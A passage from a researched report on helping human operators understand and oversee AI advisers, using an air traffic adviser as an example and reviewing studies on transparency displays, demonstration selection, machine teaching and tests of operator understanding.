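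To follow the heuristic on modes, the adviser would show a line such as "14 aircraft in sector; shortcuts stop above 15". The controller could then see the switch coming, instead of having to notice a label that changes afterwards. To follow the heuristic on predictable behaviour, the adviser would show a note after an update saying that the new policy uses speed reductions to handle overtaking aircraft. Both additions would take little work, because the first comes from a written rule and the second from a comparison the supplier should be making anyway.

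Predicting the policy's next proposal is harder. The designer can run the policy on a forecast of the traffic and display the result, for example "if 412 is still level in 3 minutes, turn 87 left". But if the forecast is wrong, perhaps because the wind changes, the policy may never propose that turn, and the controller may already have planned around it. The display should therefore mark predicted proposals as provisional, and a trial should count how often the adviser's actual proposals differ from them.

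Jalaeian and colleagues drew their heuristics from a review of 120 articles. Eight practitioners then applied a first version to five designs, and 13 others used a revised version to rate two technologies each. Both groups commented on the heuristics, and the researchers revised them again. This process tests whether designers can understand and apply the heuristics, but not whether operators perform better with displays that follow them. Jalaeian and colleagues say that this still needs to be evaluated.

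### Uncertainty

Several studies support showing users how confident the AI is. *Engaging with AI* (2025) compared several interface features for AI-assisted decisions and found that users performed significantly better when they could see the AI's confidence level. A chart comparing the user's performance with the AI's had a borderline effect, and asking users for feedback had no significant effect on performance, satisfaction or trust.

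A confidence figure is useful only if it is accurate. If the adviser attaches "94% chance that no further clearance will be needed" to 500 proposals, about 30 should need another clearance. If 90 do, the true figure is 82%, and the display encourages controllers to rely on the adviser more than they should. The supplier should repeat this check for each kind of traffic, because the figures can be accurate overall but too high in storms and too low on clear days.

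The adviser's confidence can be accurate on average and still mislead the controller when an input is wrong. The adviser calculates its confidence from the same weight estimate it uses for its proposal. If that estimate is 15 tonnes too low, the adviser can propose a climb the aircraft can't make, with 97% confidence.

### Limits of competence

Besides showing the AI's confidence in each proposal, an interface can describe where the system tends to fail. Rieger, Schindler and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of explanation in two experiments, reported in *Explaining AI weaknesses improves human–AI performance in a dynamic control task*. Participants controlled a changing process with AI support. One group received information about a specific weakness of the AI, and another did not. The second experiment used a more demanding task and added a third group who worked without AI.

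The informed group performed better, particularly when the AI was wrong. Knowing about the weakness did not lower people's trust once they had used the system, which should reassure suppliers who fear that disclosing a weakness will put operators off. In the harder experiment, people also performed better with AI support than when working manually. This result is more relevant to an AI that advises on a control task than results from sorting reviews or buildings, because the situation kept changing while people worked. But the participants learned about the weakness from instructions, so the experiments do not show that a warning on the live display would work as well.

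Explaining an AI's strengths and weaknesses may have only a modest advantage over showing its confidence level. In a study reported in *Beyond Predictions* (2025), 272 people estimated income levels, either in a control group or with one of four kinds of help and feedback from an AI. Information about the AI's performance improved their results, but these explanations calibrated their trust only slightly better than confidence levels alone.

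Both approaches depend on the developer knowing the weakness. Developers can find some weaknesses by searching for surprises before use, such as poor proposals for overtaking aircraft, and the display can flag these when they come up. For weaknesses that nobody has found, Jalaeian and colleagues recommend showing the system's picture of the world beside other information, so that the operator can spot a mismatch that the system cannot detect. Van de Merwe's presentation sets out a similar idea for ships. The display shows the objects the system has detected, then the risks, the planned action and its execution. A navigator who can see a fishing boat from the window but not among the detected objects knows that the plan ignores it.

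The same approach would help with the most dangerous row of the expectation table, where the controller has not entered a descent. A small label beside the aircraft, "planning on level flight", would show her that the adviser's plan leaves out the descent. *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction* (Schrills and Franke, 2026) gives a theoretical reason for such a label. Schrills and Franke treat the person and the machine as one control loop that uses machine data and human knowledge, and argue that stale or missing information on either side degrades everything that follows. They present their model as a design aid that still needs validation.

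### Reading time, clutter and competing alarms

Everything added to the display takes some of the controller's attention from the traffic. If she receives 30 proposals an hour and needs 2 seconds to read each one on a level 1 display, she spends one minute an hour reading. That rises to six minutes if a level 3 display takes 12 seconds. These figures are invented, but a designer can measure the real ones in an afternoon, and should do so in heavy traffic, when proposals arrive fastest and the controller has the least time for each.

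Skraaning and colleagues say that a 2009 control-room experiment showed how transparency can overload operators and distract them from their main tasks. In a study by Tatasciore and colleagues, people who could choose their own level of transparency used the automation no more accurately than with a fixed level. A better starting point for the adviser is probably a fixed display that shows the mode, the proposal and one reason the operator can check, with the rest available with one click.

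One alarm can hide another, a risk that Boeing's simulator tests of MCAS left out. Jalaeian and colleagues recommend giving each important signal its own combination of features, such as colour, shape and sound, and spreading signals between sight and hearing so that they don't mask one another. They also recommend showing alarms in context. For example, a marathon runner's normal resting heart rate can fall below a hospital's alarm threshold. A display that showed the patient's usual rate would let a nurse see at once that the threshold is wrong for that patient.

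They also rank how forcefully a system can intervene. At the lowest level, it does nothing or only displays data. At successively higher levels, it highlights something, makes a recommendation, interrupts the user until they respond, blocks their work, or takes control. They advise using the least forceful option that will do, because misleading advice does more damage the harder it is to ignore. The adviser makes recommendations, which puts it in the middle. A pop-up that the controller had to dismiss before dealing with another aircraft would move it up a level, and a false conflict warning would then delay her when she had the least time to spare.

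### Physical controls that move

A screen is not the only place to show what a system is doing. Goedicke, Sirkin and colleagues (2026), in *Bring Buttons Back*, propose buttons, switches and knobs that the automation can move, so that the control an operator uses also shows the system's state. They describe three kinds of behaviour:

- The control changes position by itself. A switch flips when the automation turns something on, or a pressed button pops out when a task is finished.
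- The control resists or disappears when using it would be unsafe. A button that connects a generator to the power grid becomes easier to press as the two come into step.
- The control makes itself more prominent. A cover opens over an emergency stop button when a chemical process becomes unstable.

A control that moves by itself could reduce mode confusion. If the adviser's mode were a physical switch on the desk that moved when the sixteenth aircraft arrived, the controller might see or hear it move, and could push it back with the same hand movement she would use to set it. A control that resists actions the system judges unsafe is riskier, because the system may be wrong. Goedicke and colleagues allow for designs in which the user can override the resistance by using more force.

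Goedicke and colleagues have built early prototypes, including a button that can release itself and resist being pressed, but have not shown that such controls help operators. They say the mechanics need to become more robust first. Some audio mixing desks have faders that move by themselves, which shows that the basic idea is practical.

The Boeing 737's thrust levers and trim wheel already move with the automation, but that did not prevent the Turkish Airlines or MAX accidents. A moving control can draw the operator's attention to a change, but the operator still has to know what the change means.

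## Choosing demonstrations that teach how the system behaves

The air traffic adviser's display can explain the current proposal to the controller, but it does little to prepare her for the next one. She also has to learn the regularities in the adviser's policy, and the obvious way is to watch it handle a lot of traffic. An instructor may have thousands of recorded conflicts and only one afternoon, so someone has to choose which ones to show.

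Researchers in AI and robotics have written programs that choose which demonstrations to show people. Some programs pick the situations where the choice of action matters most. Others start from a theory of how people learn from behaviour and pick the examples that, according to the theory, would teach them the most. So far, researchers have tested these programs with members of the public, using games and small simulated worlds.

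### Why random examples teach little

Most of what a competent system does is routine. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, point out that a recording of a self-driving car may show an hour in a traffic jam, and that people watching long recordings may give up or stop paying attention before anything important happens. A clip of the car on a clear highway is shorter, but it doesn't show what the car does when another driver cuts in.

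Clips picked at random mostly show the same common situations as the full recording. The adviser handles conflicts worst when one aircraft is overtaking another. If one conflict in a hundred is of this kind, 20 conflicts picked at random have only an 18% chance of including one.

### Situations where the choice matters most

Amir and Amir's program gives every situation an importance score:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

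Q(s, a) is the system's estimate of the total future reward if it takes action a in situation s and follows its policy afterwards. The score is the value of the best action minus the value of the worst. It is close to zero when a driver chooses between two streets that lead to the destination equally fast, and higher at a highway exit, where missing the turn means a long delay.

The program runs the system in simulation and keeps the situations with the highest scores. It saves a short clip around each one, because a single frame would mean little. A variant also compares each new situation with the most similar one already saved and keeps the one with the higher score, so that the clips don't all show the same thing.

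Amir and Amir tested the clips with three versions of a Pac-Man player, trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. They recruited 40 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants watched clips of two versions and chose the one they would like to play on their behalf, earning a ten-cent bonus for each correct choice. The odds of choosing the better player were about 2.4 times as high with the high-scoring clips as with random clips, and 12 times as high as with clips from the start of the game. The opening clips misled some participants, who thought the best player would soon lose because it took more risks early on.

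In a second experiment, with 48 people, the variant that avoids similar clips helped further when the two players were closest in skill. Participants' confidence was a poor indicator of how well they chose. In one comparison in the first experiment, they chose significantly better with the high-scoring clips than with random ones but felt no more confident.

These experiments measured whether people could pick the better of two systems. An operator rarely gets that choice and instead needs to predict how her system will behave.

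### Critical states

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, came closer to the operator's problem by asking when people would take control. They call a situation a critical state if the best action is worth much more than the average one:

max Q(s, a) − average Q(s, a) > t

The average covers all the available actions, and the researcher sets the threshold t. Huang and colleagues also define a critical state as one where the policy nearly always picks the same action. This definition needs no Q values, but it works only if engineers have trained the policy to vary its actions when the choice hardly matters. Otherwise almost every state may look critical. Even with policies trained this way, Huang and colleagues found the definition based on Q values more reliable.

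A supervisor who has seen a system's critical states can reject the system before use if it takes a wrong action in one of them or treats a harmless situation as critical. During use, she can leave the system alone in situations like those it handled well, and take over in a dangerous situation that was not among the critical states she saw.

The second use is hard for people. Huang and colleagues ran an experiment based on the video game Pong, in which they showed 72 Mechanical Turk recruits either a success rate or a set of critical states. Some sets contained a deliberate error. People who saw the system make a wrong move trusted it significantly less, but people whose set left out an important state did not, even though the omission meant that the system would probably miss balls coming from above. Nearly half of those who saw a correct set still took control in situations like the ones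 the system had just handled properly.

In the main experiment, 60 participants each judged two policies for driving a simulated car on a highway. One group saw ten critical states for each policy, another saw random states, and a third watched each policy drive for a minute. Only the group that saw critical states took control from the worse policy significantly more often than from the better one. They also gave the better policy higher trust ratings, but that difference was not statistically significant.

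The same group took control less often overall than the other two groups, even from the worse policy. This is a reason for caution, because the worse policy failed in at least two of the seven dangerous situations in the test. The significant result combines all seven, so it doesn't show that people took over when they needed to.

### What the scores leave out

Suppose the adviser has four options in each of two conflicts, with the estimated values below. The values are all negative because the adviser's reward function only deducts points.

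| | Conflict A | Conflict B |
|---|---|---|
| Descend | −2 | −2 |
| Turn | −8 | −298 |
| Climb | −10 | −400 |
| Do nothing | −500 | −500 |
| Best minus worst | 498 | 498 |
| Best minus average | 128 | 298 |
| Best minus second best | 6 | 296 |

Amir and Amir's score gives the two conflicts equal importance because doing nothing is equally bad in both. They acknowledge that the score makes less sense when a system has many possible actions, since the system would never consider the worst one. Huang and colleagues' measure ranks conflict B higher, as does the variant of the importance score in the last row, which appears in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022).

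Conflict A may be the better example for teaching. Only a descent would resolve conflict B, so an experienced controller would probably expect the adviser to propose one even without seeing the demonstration. Any of three clearances would resolve conflict A, and the controller has no obvious way of knowing which one the adviser will propose. All these scores identify situations where a mistake by the system would have serious consequences, but they don't account for what the operator already expects.

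The scores also come from the system's own estimates, so Amir and Amir warn that a poorly trained system may give low scores to situations people would consider important. If the adviser badly underestimates the danger of one kind of conflict, its highest-scoring clips may leave it out, and the controller will not know that anything is missing. Amir and Amir suggest combining the estimates of several systems.

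Another objection is that the highest-scoring moments can come too late to explain much. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that in some Pac-Man scenarios, the highest importance scores went to moments when the player was right beside the food, which are not necessarily good examples of the positions the player should aim for. Researchers still use the score as a baseline, for instance in the user study in *From Actions to Words* (2025).

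### Machine teaching

**Machine teaching** assumes that a learner draws conclusions from examples in a known way, and looks for the smallest set of examples that would lead that learner to the right conclusion. Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022), at Carnegie Mellon University, applied this to robots in *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They assume that people infer a reward function from behaviour, much as someone who sees a neighbour walk around a puddle infers that she dislikes wet shoes, and gets some idea of how much from the length of her detour. Computer scientists call this kind of inference **inverse reinforcement learning**, because ordinary reinforcement learning starts with the reward function and produces the behaviour.

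In this work, the reward for each step is a weighted sum of features. The learner knows what the features are, such as mud and battery recharging, but not their weights. Each demonstration rules out the weights under which the robot would have done better to act differently. The test for this is:

w · [μ(π\*, s) − μ(π′, s)] ≥ 0

- w is a set of weights that the learner might believe in, with one number for each feature.
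- s is the situation in which the demonstration starts.
- π\* is the robot's actual policy.
- π′ is the policy the learner expects, which is the best one under their present belief about the weights.
- μ(π, s) is the list of feature totals that the robot can expect to collect if it starts in s and follows policy π. In full, μ(π, s) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …]. Here φ(s₀), φ(s₁) and so on list the features present at each step, γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later steps count for less, and E is the average over anything that depends on chance.
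- The dot means multiplying each weight by the matching total and adding up the results.

In words, the robot's route must score at least as well as the route the learner expected. Any weights that fail this test cannot explain what the robot did. If every possible set of weights is a point in space, the test divides that space in two along a flat boundary and keeps one side, which is why Lee and colleagues call it a half-space constraint. The smaller the region that survives a demonstration, the more the demonstration has taught, at least in theory. (Similar constraints can also test whether the AI system itself has the intended priorities.)

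### The delivery robot

Lee and colleagues illustrate the method with a robot that delivers packages across a small grid. Its weights are −3 for crossing a patch of mud, 3.5 for recharging its battery and −1 for each action. A learner who sees only the robot's route does not know these numbers.

In the first demonstration, the robot avoids some mud by taking a detour that adds two actions. If the direct route takes five actions, it scores −8 (−3 for the mud and −1 for each action), while the detour scores −7, so the detour is better. In the second demonstration, a learner who now thinks mud carries a very large penalty expects the robot to take a detour that adds four actions. Instead, the robot drives straight through, because the direct route again scores −8 and the detour would score −9.

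The table shows how these routes become constraints. Each set of totals lists mud, recharges and actions, in that order. To keep the sums simple, the table leaves out chance and treats γ as 1.

| | First demonstration | Second demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Totals for the robot's route | 0, 0, 7 | 1, 0, 5 |
| Totals for the expected route | 1, 0, 5 | 0, 0, 9 |
| Difference | −1, 0, 2 | 1, 0, −4 |
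| Constraint | −w(mud) + 2w(action) ≥ 0 | w(mud) − 4w(action) ≥ 0 |
| If each action costs 1 | w(mud) is −2 or lower | w(mud) is −4 or higher |
| What the learner can conclude | Mud costs at least two actions | Mud costs at most four actions |

The second demonstration is easy to misread because Lee and colleagues describe the robot as facing two mud patches. The sums agree only if the direct route crosses just one of them. Crossing both would bring the total to 6, so the robot would have taken the four-action detour instead. AIhub's *Interview with Mike Lee* (2024) supports this reading, because Lee says the robot crosses a long stretch of mud along its shorter axis.

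The learner can work out only how the weights compare with one another, because the robot would take the same routes if the designer multiplied all three by ten. Lee and colleagues therefore scale the weights so that the sum of their squares is 1.

Two more demonstrations could show that the robot will take two extra actions to recharge, but not four. The learner would then know that recharging and avoiding mud are each worth between two and four actions. That is not enough to predict whether the robot will cross mud to reach a recharging station when doing so adds no actions. It will, because recharging is worth 3.5 actions and avoiding mud is worth only 3, but the learner needs a demonstration that involves both features to learn this.

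### Surprising the learner by the right amount

In his doctoral thesis, *Improving the Transparency of Agent Decision Making to Humans Using Demonstrations*, Lee (2024) counts 25,600 possible demonstrations for the delivery task. The simplest way to use the constraints to choose among them is to pick the one that rules out the most weights. But participants in one of his experiments rated a demonstration as less informative the more weights it ruled out. Lee told AIhub that demonstrations that ruled out many weights overwhelmed people, who struggle when one example teaches too much at once.

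One problem was that the program compared the robot's route with some alternatives that people would not expect. Standard inverse reinforcement learning creates an alternative by changing one action and then having the robot take the best route from there. The result can be a route that detours around mud and then goes through it anyway, which no set of weights would explain. Someone who thinks the robot is penalized for driving through mud expects it to avoid mud for the whole route.

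For the 2022 study, Lee and colleagues therefore had the program sample many beliefs a learner might still hold, work out the route a learner with each belief would expect, and choose the demonstration that differed most usefully from those expectations. They also tried teaching one trade-off at a time, for example mud against actions, then recharging against actions, before combining all three.

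They recruited 216 people through Prolific, a website that finds participants for research, and analysed the results of 212. Each person learned three tasks from five or seven demonstrations per task, and then drew the robot's route on six new maps for each. A test was hard if few of the beliefs that a learner might still hold would lead to the right answer. The four groups got these shares of the routes right:

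| How the program chose alternatives | One trade-off at a time? | Easy tests | Hard tests | All tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed one action | No | 91% | 39% | 67% |
| Changed one action | Yes | 88% | 35% | 66% |
| Predicted what the learner expects | No | 75% | 42% | 63% |
| Predicted what the learner expects | Yes | 91% | 45% | 68% |

When the groups were combined in pairs, predicting what the learner expects raised scores on hard tests from 37% to 44% and lowered them on easy tests from 90% to 83%. Both differences were statistically significant, but the method made no significant difference across all the tests together. People also found it more mentally demanding. Lee and colleagues suggest that the first few demonstrations may have departed too far from what people expected.

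In the table, the loss on easy tests came entirely from the group that saw surprising demonstrations without learning one trade-off at a time, so teaching one trade-off at a time may prevent it. This is weak evidence, because that teaching had no significant effect when Lee and colleagues compared everyone who had it with everyone who did not. The group that did badly also saw slightly less informative demonstrations in two of the tasks, because Lee and colleagues wanted every group to see the same number of demonstrations.

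### Demonstrate, test, correct

A fixed set of demonstrations cannot help a learner who misses the point of the first one. The results of the 2022 study suggested to the researchers that their lessons had moved on too quickly from the early ideas. Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024), in *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, added tests during the teaching:

1. The program picks a lesson, such as the limits on the cost of mud, and shows demonstrations that teach it.
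2. The learner draws the route they think the robot would take on a new map, which looks different from the demonstrations and has more clutter.
3. If the route is wrong, the program shows the correct one and how the learner's differs.
4. The program works out which trade-off the learner got wrong and shows a simple demonstration of it.
5. The learner takes another test. After a second mistake, the program continues with tests and corrections alone until the learner gets one right, and then moves on to the next lesson.

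To choose suitable examples, the program estimates what the learner believes. It does this with a **particle filter**, a large collection of guesses. Each guess, or particle, is one possible set of weights, paired with a number for how plausible it is that the learner believes those weights.

Suppose three of the guesses are that crossing mud is as bad as taking one action, three actions and six actions. The two-action detour makes the guess of one less plausible, and the refusal of a four-action detour does the same to the guess of six. Guesses that satisfy a constraint remain equally plausible, while those that violate it lose more plausibility the further they are from the boundary. If the learner then draws a long detour around a single mud patch, the program shifts plausibility back towards six and can choose its next demonstration to correct that belief. If an answer conflicts strongly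 with all the plausible guesses, the program resets the filter. The group's earlier model could not handle such an answer well, because it treated a belief as gone once a demonstration had ruled it out.

Lee and colleagues tested the method on 206 people from Prolific and excluded two, leaving 68 in each of three groups. One group saw only demonstrations. Another also took tests and saw the correct answers. The third had the complete loop, which added remedial demonstrations and further tests. The median number of demonstrations and tests was the same in each group, at 11 for the delivery task and 22 for a harder task in which the robot could pick up a skateboard to travel more efficiently.

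The researchers measured **regret**, which is the reward for the best route minus the reward for the route the participant drew. Someone who sends the delivery robot through the mud in the first demonstration scores −8 instead of −7, so their regret is 1. With the weights scaled as Lee and colleagues describe, this regret is about 0.21.

Average regret was 0.42 with demonstrations alone and 0.24 with the complete loop, a reduction of 43%. The group with tests but no remedial teaching averaged 0.29, not significantly different from either. Most of the improvement came from the skateboard task, where regret fell from 0.62 to 0.33. In the delivery task, regret averaged only 0.18 across all three groups, or a little less than one wasted action per test, so the loop had little room to reduce it.

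Part of the gain may come from practice at drawing routes, since the group with demonstrations alone had none before the final test. If so, less of the gain is due to the particle filter, though the loop is no less useful to an instructor. The study did not include a group that had remedial lessons without the filter.

Participants could not tell how much the loop had helped. The three groups rated their understanding of the robot similarly, even though their results differed. In the skateboard task, people who had tests without remedial demonstrations found the teaching less usable than those with no tests, and some asked for more demonstrations to clear up their confusion. An instructor who tests operators should therefore have another example ready for those who answer wrongly.

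Demonstrations may also be better than stating the weights. In the AIhub interview, Lee said that teaching by demonstration reduced regret by 64% compared with a baseline, which appears to have been telling people the reward function. The advantage was much greater in the harder task, and Lee suggested that stating the reward function may be enough for an easy one. The demonstrations also took more mental effort.

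### Learning from wrong examples

Mathematics teachers sometimes show a wrong solution and ask the class to find the mistake. Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, a thesis that appeared online in August 2026, tried this with the delivery and skateboard tasks. She based wrong demonstrations on common mistakes from the 2024 study, such as cutting through mud where the robot would go around it.

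Narayan recruited 39 people through Prolific. In the practice tests, one group predicted the robot's route, another also explained their predictions, and a third explained what was wrong with an incorrect route and then corrected it. Everyone took a test straight afterwards, and 30 people came back 24 to 36 hours later for a second test.

Narayan's results do not establish that wrong examples and explanations improve how well people remember the policy, although the abstract says the findings suggest it. The two groups that wrote explanations did slightly better on the later test than on the first, and the other group did slightly worse, but differences this large could easily arise by chance (p = 0.59 for correct answers and p = 0.23 for regret). The results supported none of Narayan's six hypotheses. Each group had 8 to 12 people left, so the study could have missed a real benefit. Narayan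 estimates that a proper test would need at least 20 people per group and perhaps 40.

The written explanations are more useful because they give evidence about the main assumption of machine teaching, which is that people reason about costs and trade-offs, as in inverse reinforcement learning. Of the 25 people who had to explain their answers, 15 mostly reasoned this way, and they also predicted the robot's route better than most of the others. Two people mainly copied earlier demonstrations, and most of the rest mainly restated the task or said how confused or confident they felt. The assumption seems reasonable for many people in these tasks, but a grid with a few coloured shapes that add or subtract points encourages that kind of reasoning. Lee also acknowledges in *Making AI Policies Transparent to Humans through Demonstrations* that people can struggle to take in every detail of a demonstration.

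### From grid worlds to a control room

These studies tested online recruits who learned a new task in a single session, not professional operators. The Carnegie Mellon group also replaced objects such as mud with abstract shapes so that participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge. Controllers have extensive prior knowledge, which might help them see quickly why a descent is better than a turn, or might lead them to expect the adviser to act like an experienced colleague.

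The tasks were also tiny. Narayan's delivery grid was four squares by three, and the robot in each of the group's tasks had only three features to balance. Even so, the best group of participants in the 2022 study got fewer than half of the hard tests right. Narayan says there appears to be a ceiling on how well people understand complicated policies, even after several kinds of help. This impression comes from a few experiments in one line of research, but it is a good reason not to rely on training for anything the display could show.

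A weighted sum of features may be too simple for a real system. If the system penalizes turns much more heavily near a storm than elsewhere, a single weight for turns cannot represent this, and the engineers would have to add a separate feature for turns near storms. The learner also has to know which features matter, and controllers would know the adviser's features only if the supplier told them.

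Machine teaching also assumes that the robot always acts optimally for its reward function, which training a policy does not guarantee. A controller who correctly infers that the adviser avoids extra miles and close approaches can predict what an ideal adviser would propose, but not the real one's mistakes. To learn about those, she needs to see real proposals that the adviser got wrong. This differs from Narayan's technique, in which the wrong routes were common human misunderstandings of a robot that was acting correctly.

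An instructor could still use the methods to plan a lesson about the adviser. To teach the trade-off between turns and descents, he could look for two recorded conflicts that differ mainly in how many miles a turn would add. If the adviser proposes a turn when it adds two miles and a descent when a turn would add six, controllers learn that it switches somewhere between the two. He could then pause a third recording, in which a turn would add eight miles, and ask them to predict the proposal. He would show anyone who expects a turn the correct answer, followed by another simple pair of recordings.

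To teach the adviser's hidden inputs, the instructor could take pairs of conflicts that look the same on screen but lead to different proposals, reusing examples from the search for surprises. The instructor could then reveal that one aircraft is heavier.

Controllers should probably choose some of the demonstrations themselves, because they know what puzzles them. Lee and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Peizhu Qian and Vaibhav Unhelkar in which people could request particular demonstrations. Combining demonstrations chosen by the AI with ones chosen by the learner gave the best results.

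Repeating the whole course after an update would waste time on behaviour that has not changed. Amir and Amir suggest that clips in which two systems act differently may be the most useful for comparing them. The supplier could therefore give the instructor the conflicts from its comparison where the old and new policies made different proposals, such as those in which one aircraft overtakes another.

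## Testing whether operators understand the system

After an afternoon of demonstrations, the instructor has to test what the controllers learned, because asking them is not enough. The people who studied the delivery robot rated their understanding similarly, even though some predicted its routes much better than others. An assessor can ask operators to predict what the system will do next, explain something it did, answer questions while a simulation is frozen, or catch a planted error. These tests measure different things, so an operator can do well on one and badly on another.

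### Predicting and explaining

In a prediction test, the assessor stops a recording just before the system acts and asks what the system will do. Computer scientists call this forward simulation. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) pairs it with counterfactual simulation, in which a person changes one input to get a different answer from the system. For example, the assessor might ask how much heavier flight 412 would have to be before the adviser stopped proposing a climb. A controller can often predict a proposal by remembering a similar recording, but she needs some idea of the reason for the proposal to say what would change it.

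An assessor can also ask operators to estimate how often the system will be right. *Measuring User's Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which people estimated an AI's accuracy over rounds of 12 trivia questions and were rewarded for close estimates. Such a test is useful, but a controller who correctly expects three bad proposals in 12 may still be unable to tell which three are bad.

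In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested prediction and explanation in the same people. They showed 200 online recruits jagged curves that an AI had supposedly sorted into two classes. The classes actually followed a simple rule set by the researchers: a peak in one stretch of the curve meant class A, and a valley there meant class B. Colour highlighted the stretch that mattered, accurately for one group and less accurately for three others. After 20 practice curves with feedback, participants predicted the class of 20 more, then described what they thought the AI was looking for.

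In the group with accurate highlighting, 23 of the 51 people predicted at least 16 of the 20 curves correctly. Only 12 of those 23 could name the rule, while nine named a wrong one and two reported no pattern. Of the 14 people in the group who could name the rule, 12 predicted well, but only 8 of 17 did when the highlighting was slightly off. Baer and colleagues cannot tell whether the good predictors who named a wrong rule had misunderstood the AI or just struggled to describe a curve.

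An assessor who asks only for explanations will fail some operators who can predict what the system will do, while one who asks only for predictions will pass some who misunderstand how it works. That misunderstanding may do no harm until conditions change. For example, a controller who thinks the adviser avoids climbs because pilots dislike them will predict it correctly as long as the aircraft are heavy, but will be wrong when a light one appears.

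### Five surprises that airline pilots tried to explain

Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe (2017), in *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, gave questionnaires to 202 airline pilots and got 178 usable ones back. The questionnaires described events in which the automation worked properly but surprised the crew, and asked pilots to list as many possible causes as they could. Of the five events, every pilot got the take-off event and two others.

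| What the pilot did | What the aircraft did | Why | Pilots who explained it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed a sharp turn to join the radio beam leading to the runway | Flew through the beam and came back from the other side | The turn was too tight for the autopilot's limits | 83% |
| Entered a new, lower altitude while the autopilot was levelling off | Kept climbing | The altitude capture mode was ignoring new inputs | 49% |
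| Selected a turn just after take-off | Flew straight ahead | The autopilot does not turn below a certain height | 48% |
| Entered a change of runway | Stayed on its old heading | The change left a gap in the programmed route | 29% |
| Programmed a descent with altitude restrictions | Missed the restrictions | The computer's calculations depend on position, speed and height, and the pilot cannot see them | 21% |

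The abstract gives the range as 19% to 86%, but these figures appear to be numbers of pilots printed as percentages. In the paper's results table, 19 of 89 pilots (21%) explained the descent and 86 of 178 (48%) explained the take-off event.

The percentages include only pilots whose explanations were all acceptable. The graders accepted an answer that named an accurate cause without saying how it produced the behaviour, so the test was fairly lenient in that respect. Including every pilot who gave at least one acceptable explanation raises the range to 39–91%.

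Mauro and colleagues conclude that pilots understand automation less well as it becomes more complex. Overshooting the runway beam after a sharp turn is easy to work out because it can also happen when flying by hand. The take-off and altitude events depend on autopilot rules that have no clear equivalent in manual flying. The runway and descent events depend on data and calculations inside the flight computer, which the pilot cannot easily see. This explanation is plausible, but it is based on five events, and the researchers rank their complexity only when discussing the results.

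### Why hours flown are poor evidence

The captains in the study averaged 10,854 flight hours and the first officers 2,418. How well pilots explained the events was not significantly related to their rank, years of flying, total hours, recent hours or where they had learned about automation. Pilots with more experience of automated aircraft did slightly worse, although that could be chance (p = 0.07).

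One likely reason is that flying hours are mostly routine. The Dutch survey suggests that a pilot is surprised about once in 110 flights. At that rate, a pilot may meet any particular surprise only a few times in thousands of hours, and often nobody explains it afterwards.

The study does not rule out a benefit from experience. Some events may not have applied to the aircraft a pilot was flying at the time, and the graders counted blank answers as wrong, so a low score could partly reflect unfamiliar equipment or lack of interest. Experienced pilots may also avoid or recover from situations they cannot explain, and in the Dutch survey they reported fewer surprises.

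An organisation should therefore not exempt experienced operators from a comprehension test, or accept "all our controllers have 5,000 hours" as evidence that they understand a system. Hours spent with the air traffic adviser would be even weaker evidence. A controller could work with it for a year without seeing its worst errors, and some of those hours would be with versions of the policy that the supplier has since replaced.

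### Questions during a freeze

Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) tests what an operator knows at a particular moment. The assessor stops a simulation without warning, blanks the screens, asks questions about the situation, and scores the answers against the simulator's record. For the air traffic adviser, the assessor could ask which mode the system is in, which aircraft has a clearance that nobody has entered, and what the system will propose next.

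A freeze shows when operators who understand the system have lost track of what it is doing. But operators can also pass if they know the facts without knowing what they mean. A controller may correctly answer "conflict mode" but not realise that the adviser will offer no shortcuts in that mode. A low score can also mislead, because a controller who knows where to look may not memorise something that is always on her screen.

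The case for the technique rests partly on evidence that people with better situation awareness perform better. *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification* (Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues, 2020) re-examined a review by Endsley that had averaged only the results that were statistically significant or nearly so. The review's average correlation was about 0.46, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Including all 241 results reported in 38 of the papers lowered the average to 0.29, which means that differences in awareness account for about 8% of the variation in performance rather than 21%. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a synthesis of 87 studies, also found a moderate relationship. A relationship of this size is strong enough for comparing two displays across many operators, but too weak for certifying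 an individual controller from a freeze score.

SAGAT has to be used in a simulator because real traffic cannot be frozen. In *Physiological measurement of situation awareness*, Festa, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested whether recordings of brain activity could measure awareness without interrupting the work. Even if such recordings prove reliable, they are unlikely to show what a controller expects the adviser to do.

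### Planted errors

An assessor can also insert a bad AI proposal into a simulation and see whether the operator catches it. This comes closest to the operator's real job, but it tests alertness and professional skill as well as understanding of the system. An air traffic controller may reject a proposed climb because she knows that type of aircraft can't make it, without understanding why the system proposed it.

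In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) found that understanding an AI system better does not always help people catch its errors. They had 48 people write a job application letter with an AI assistant, and planted a spelling or grammar mistake in two of every five suggestions. Half the participants watched a video on how to use the assistant, and the other half watched a longer one that also explained how it worked. The second group understood the assistant better and found it easier to use, but their letters contained more grammatical errors, and they tended to accept more of the flawed suggestions.

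Rismani and colleagues think these participants may have trusted the assistant too much. Language skills could be another explanation, because only 42% of them were native English speakers, compared with 67% of the other group. In a pilot study with eight people, the group that knew how the assistant worked had accepted a smaller share of flawed suggestions. The longer video described how the assistant produced and filtered its suggestions, but an operator also needs to know where it goes wrong.

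The frequency of planted errors also affects the test. If two in every five proposals contained an error, controllers would soon check everything. If only one in a hundred did, a controller receiving 30 proposals an hour would meet an error about every three hours and twenty minutes, and a day in the simulator would yield only two or three observations per controller.

### Operators' ratings of their own understanding

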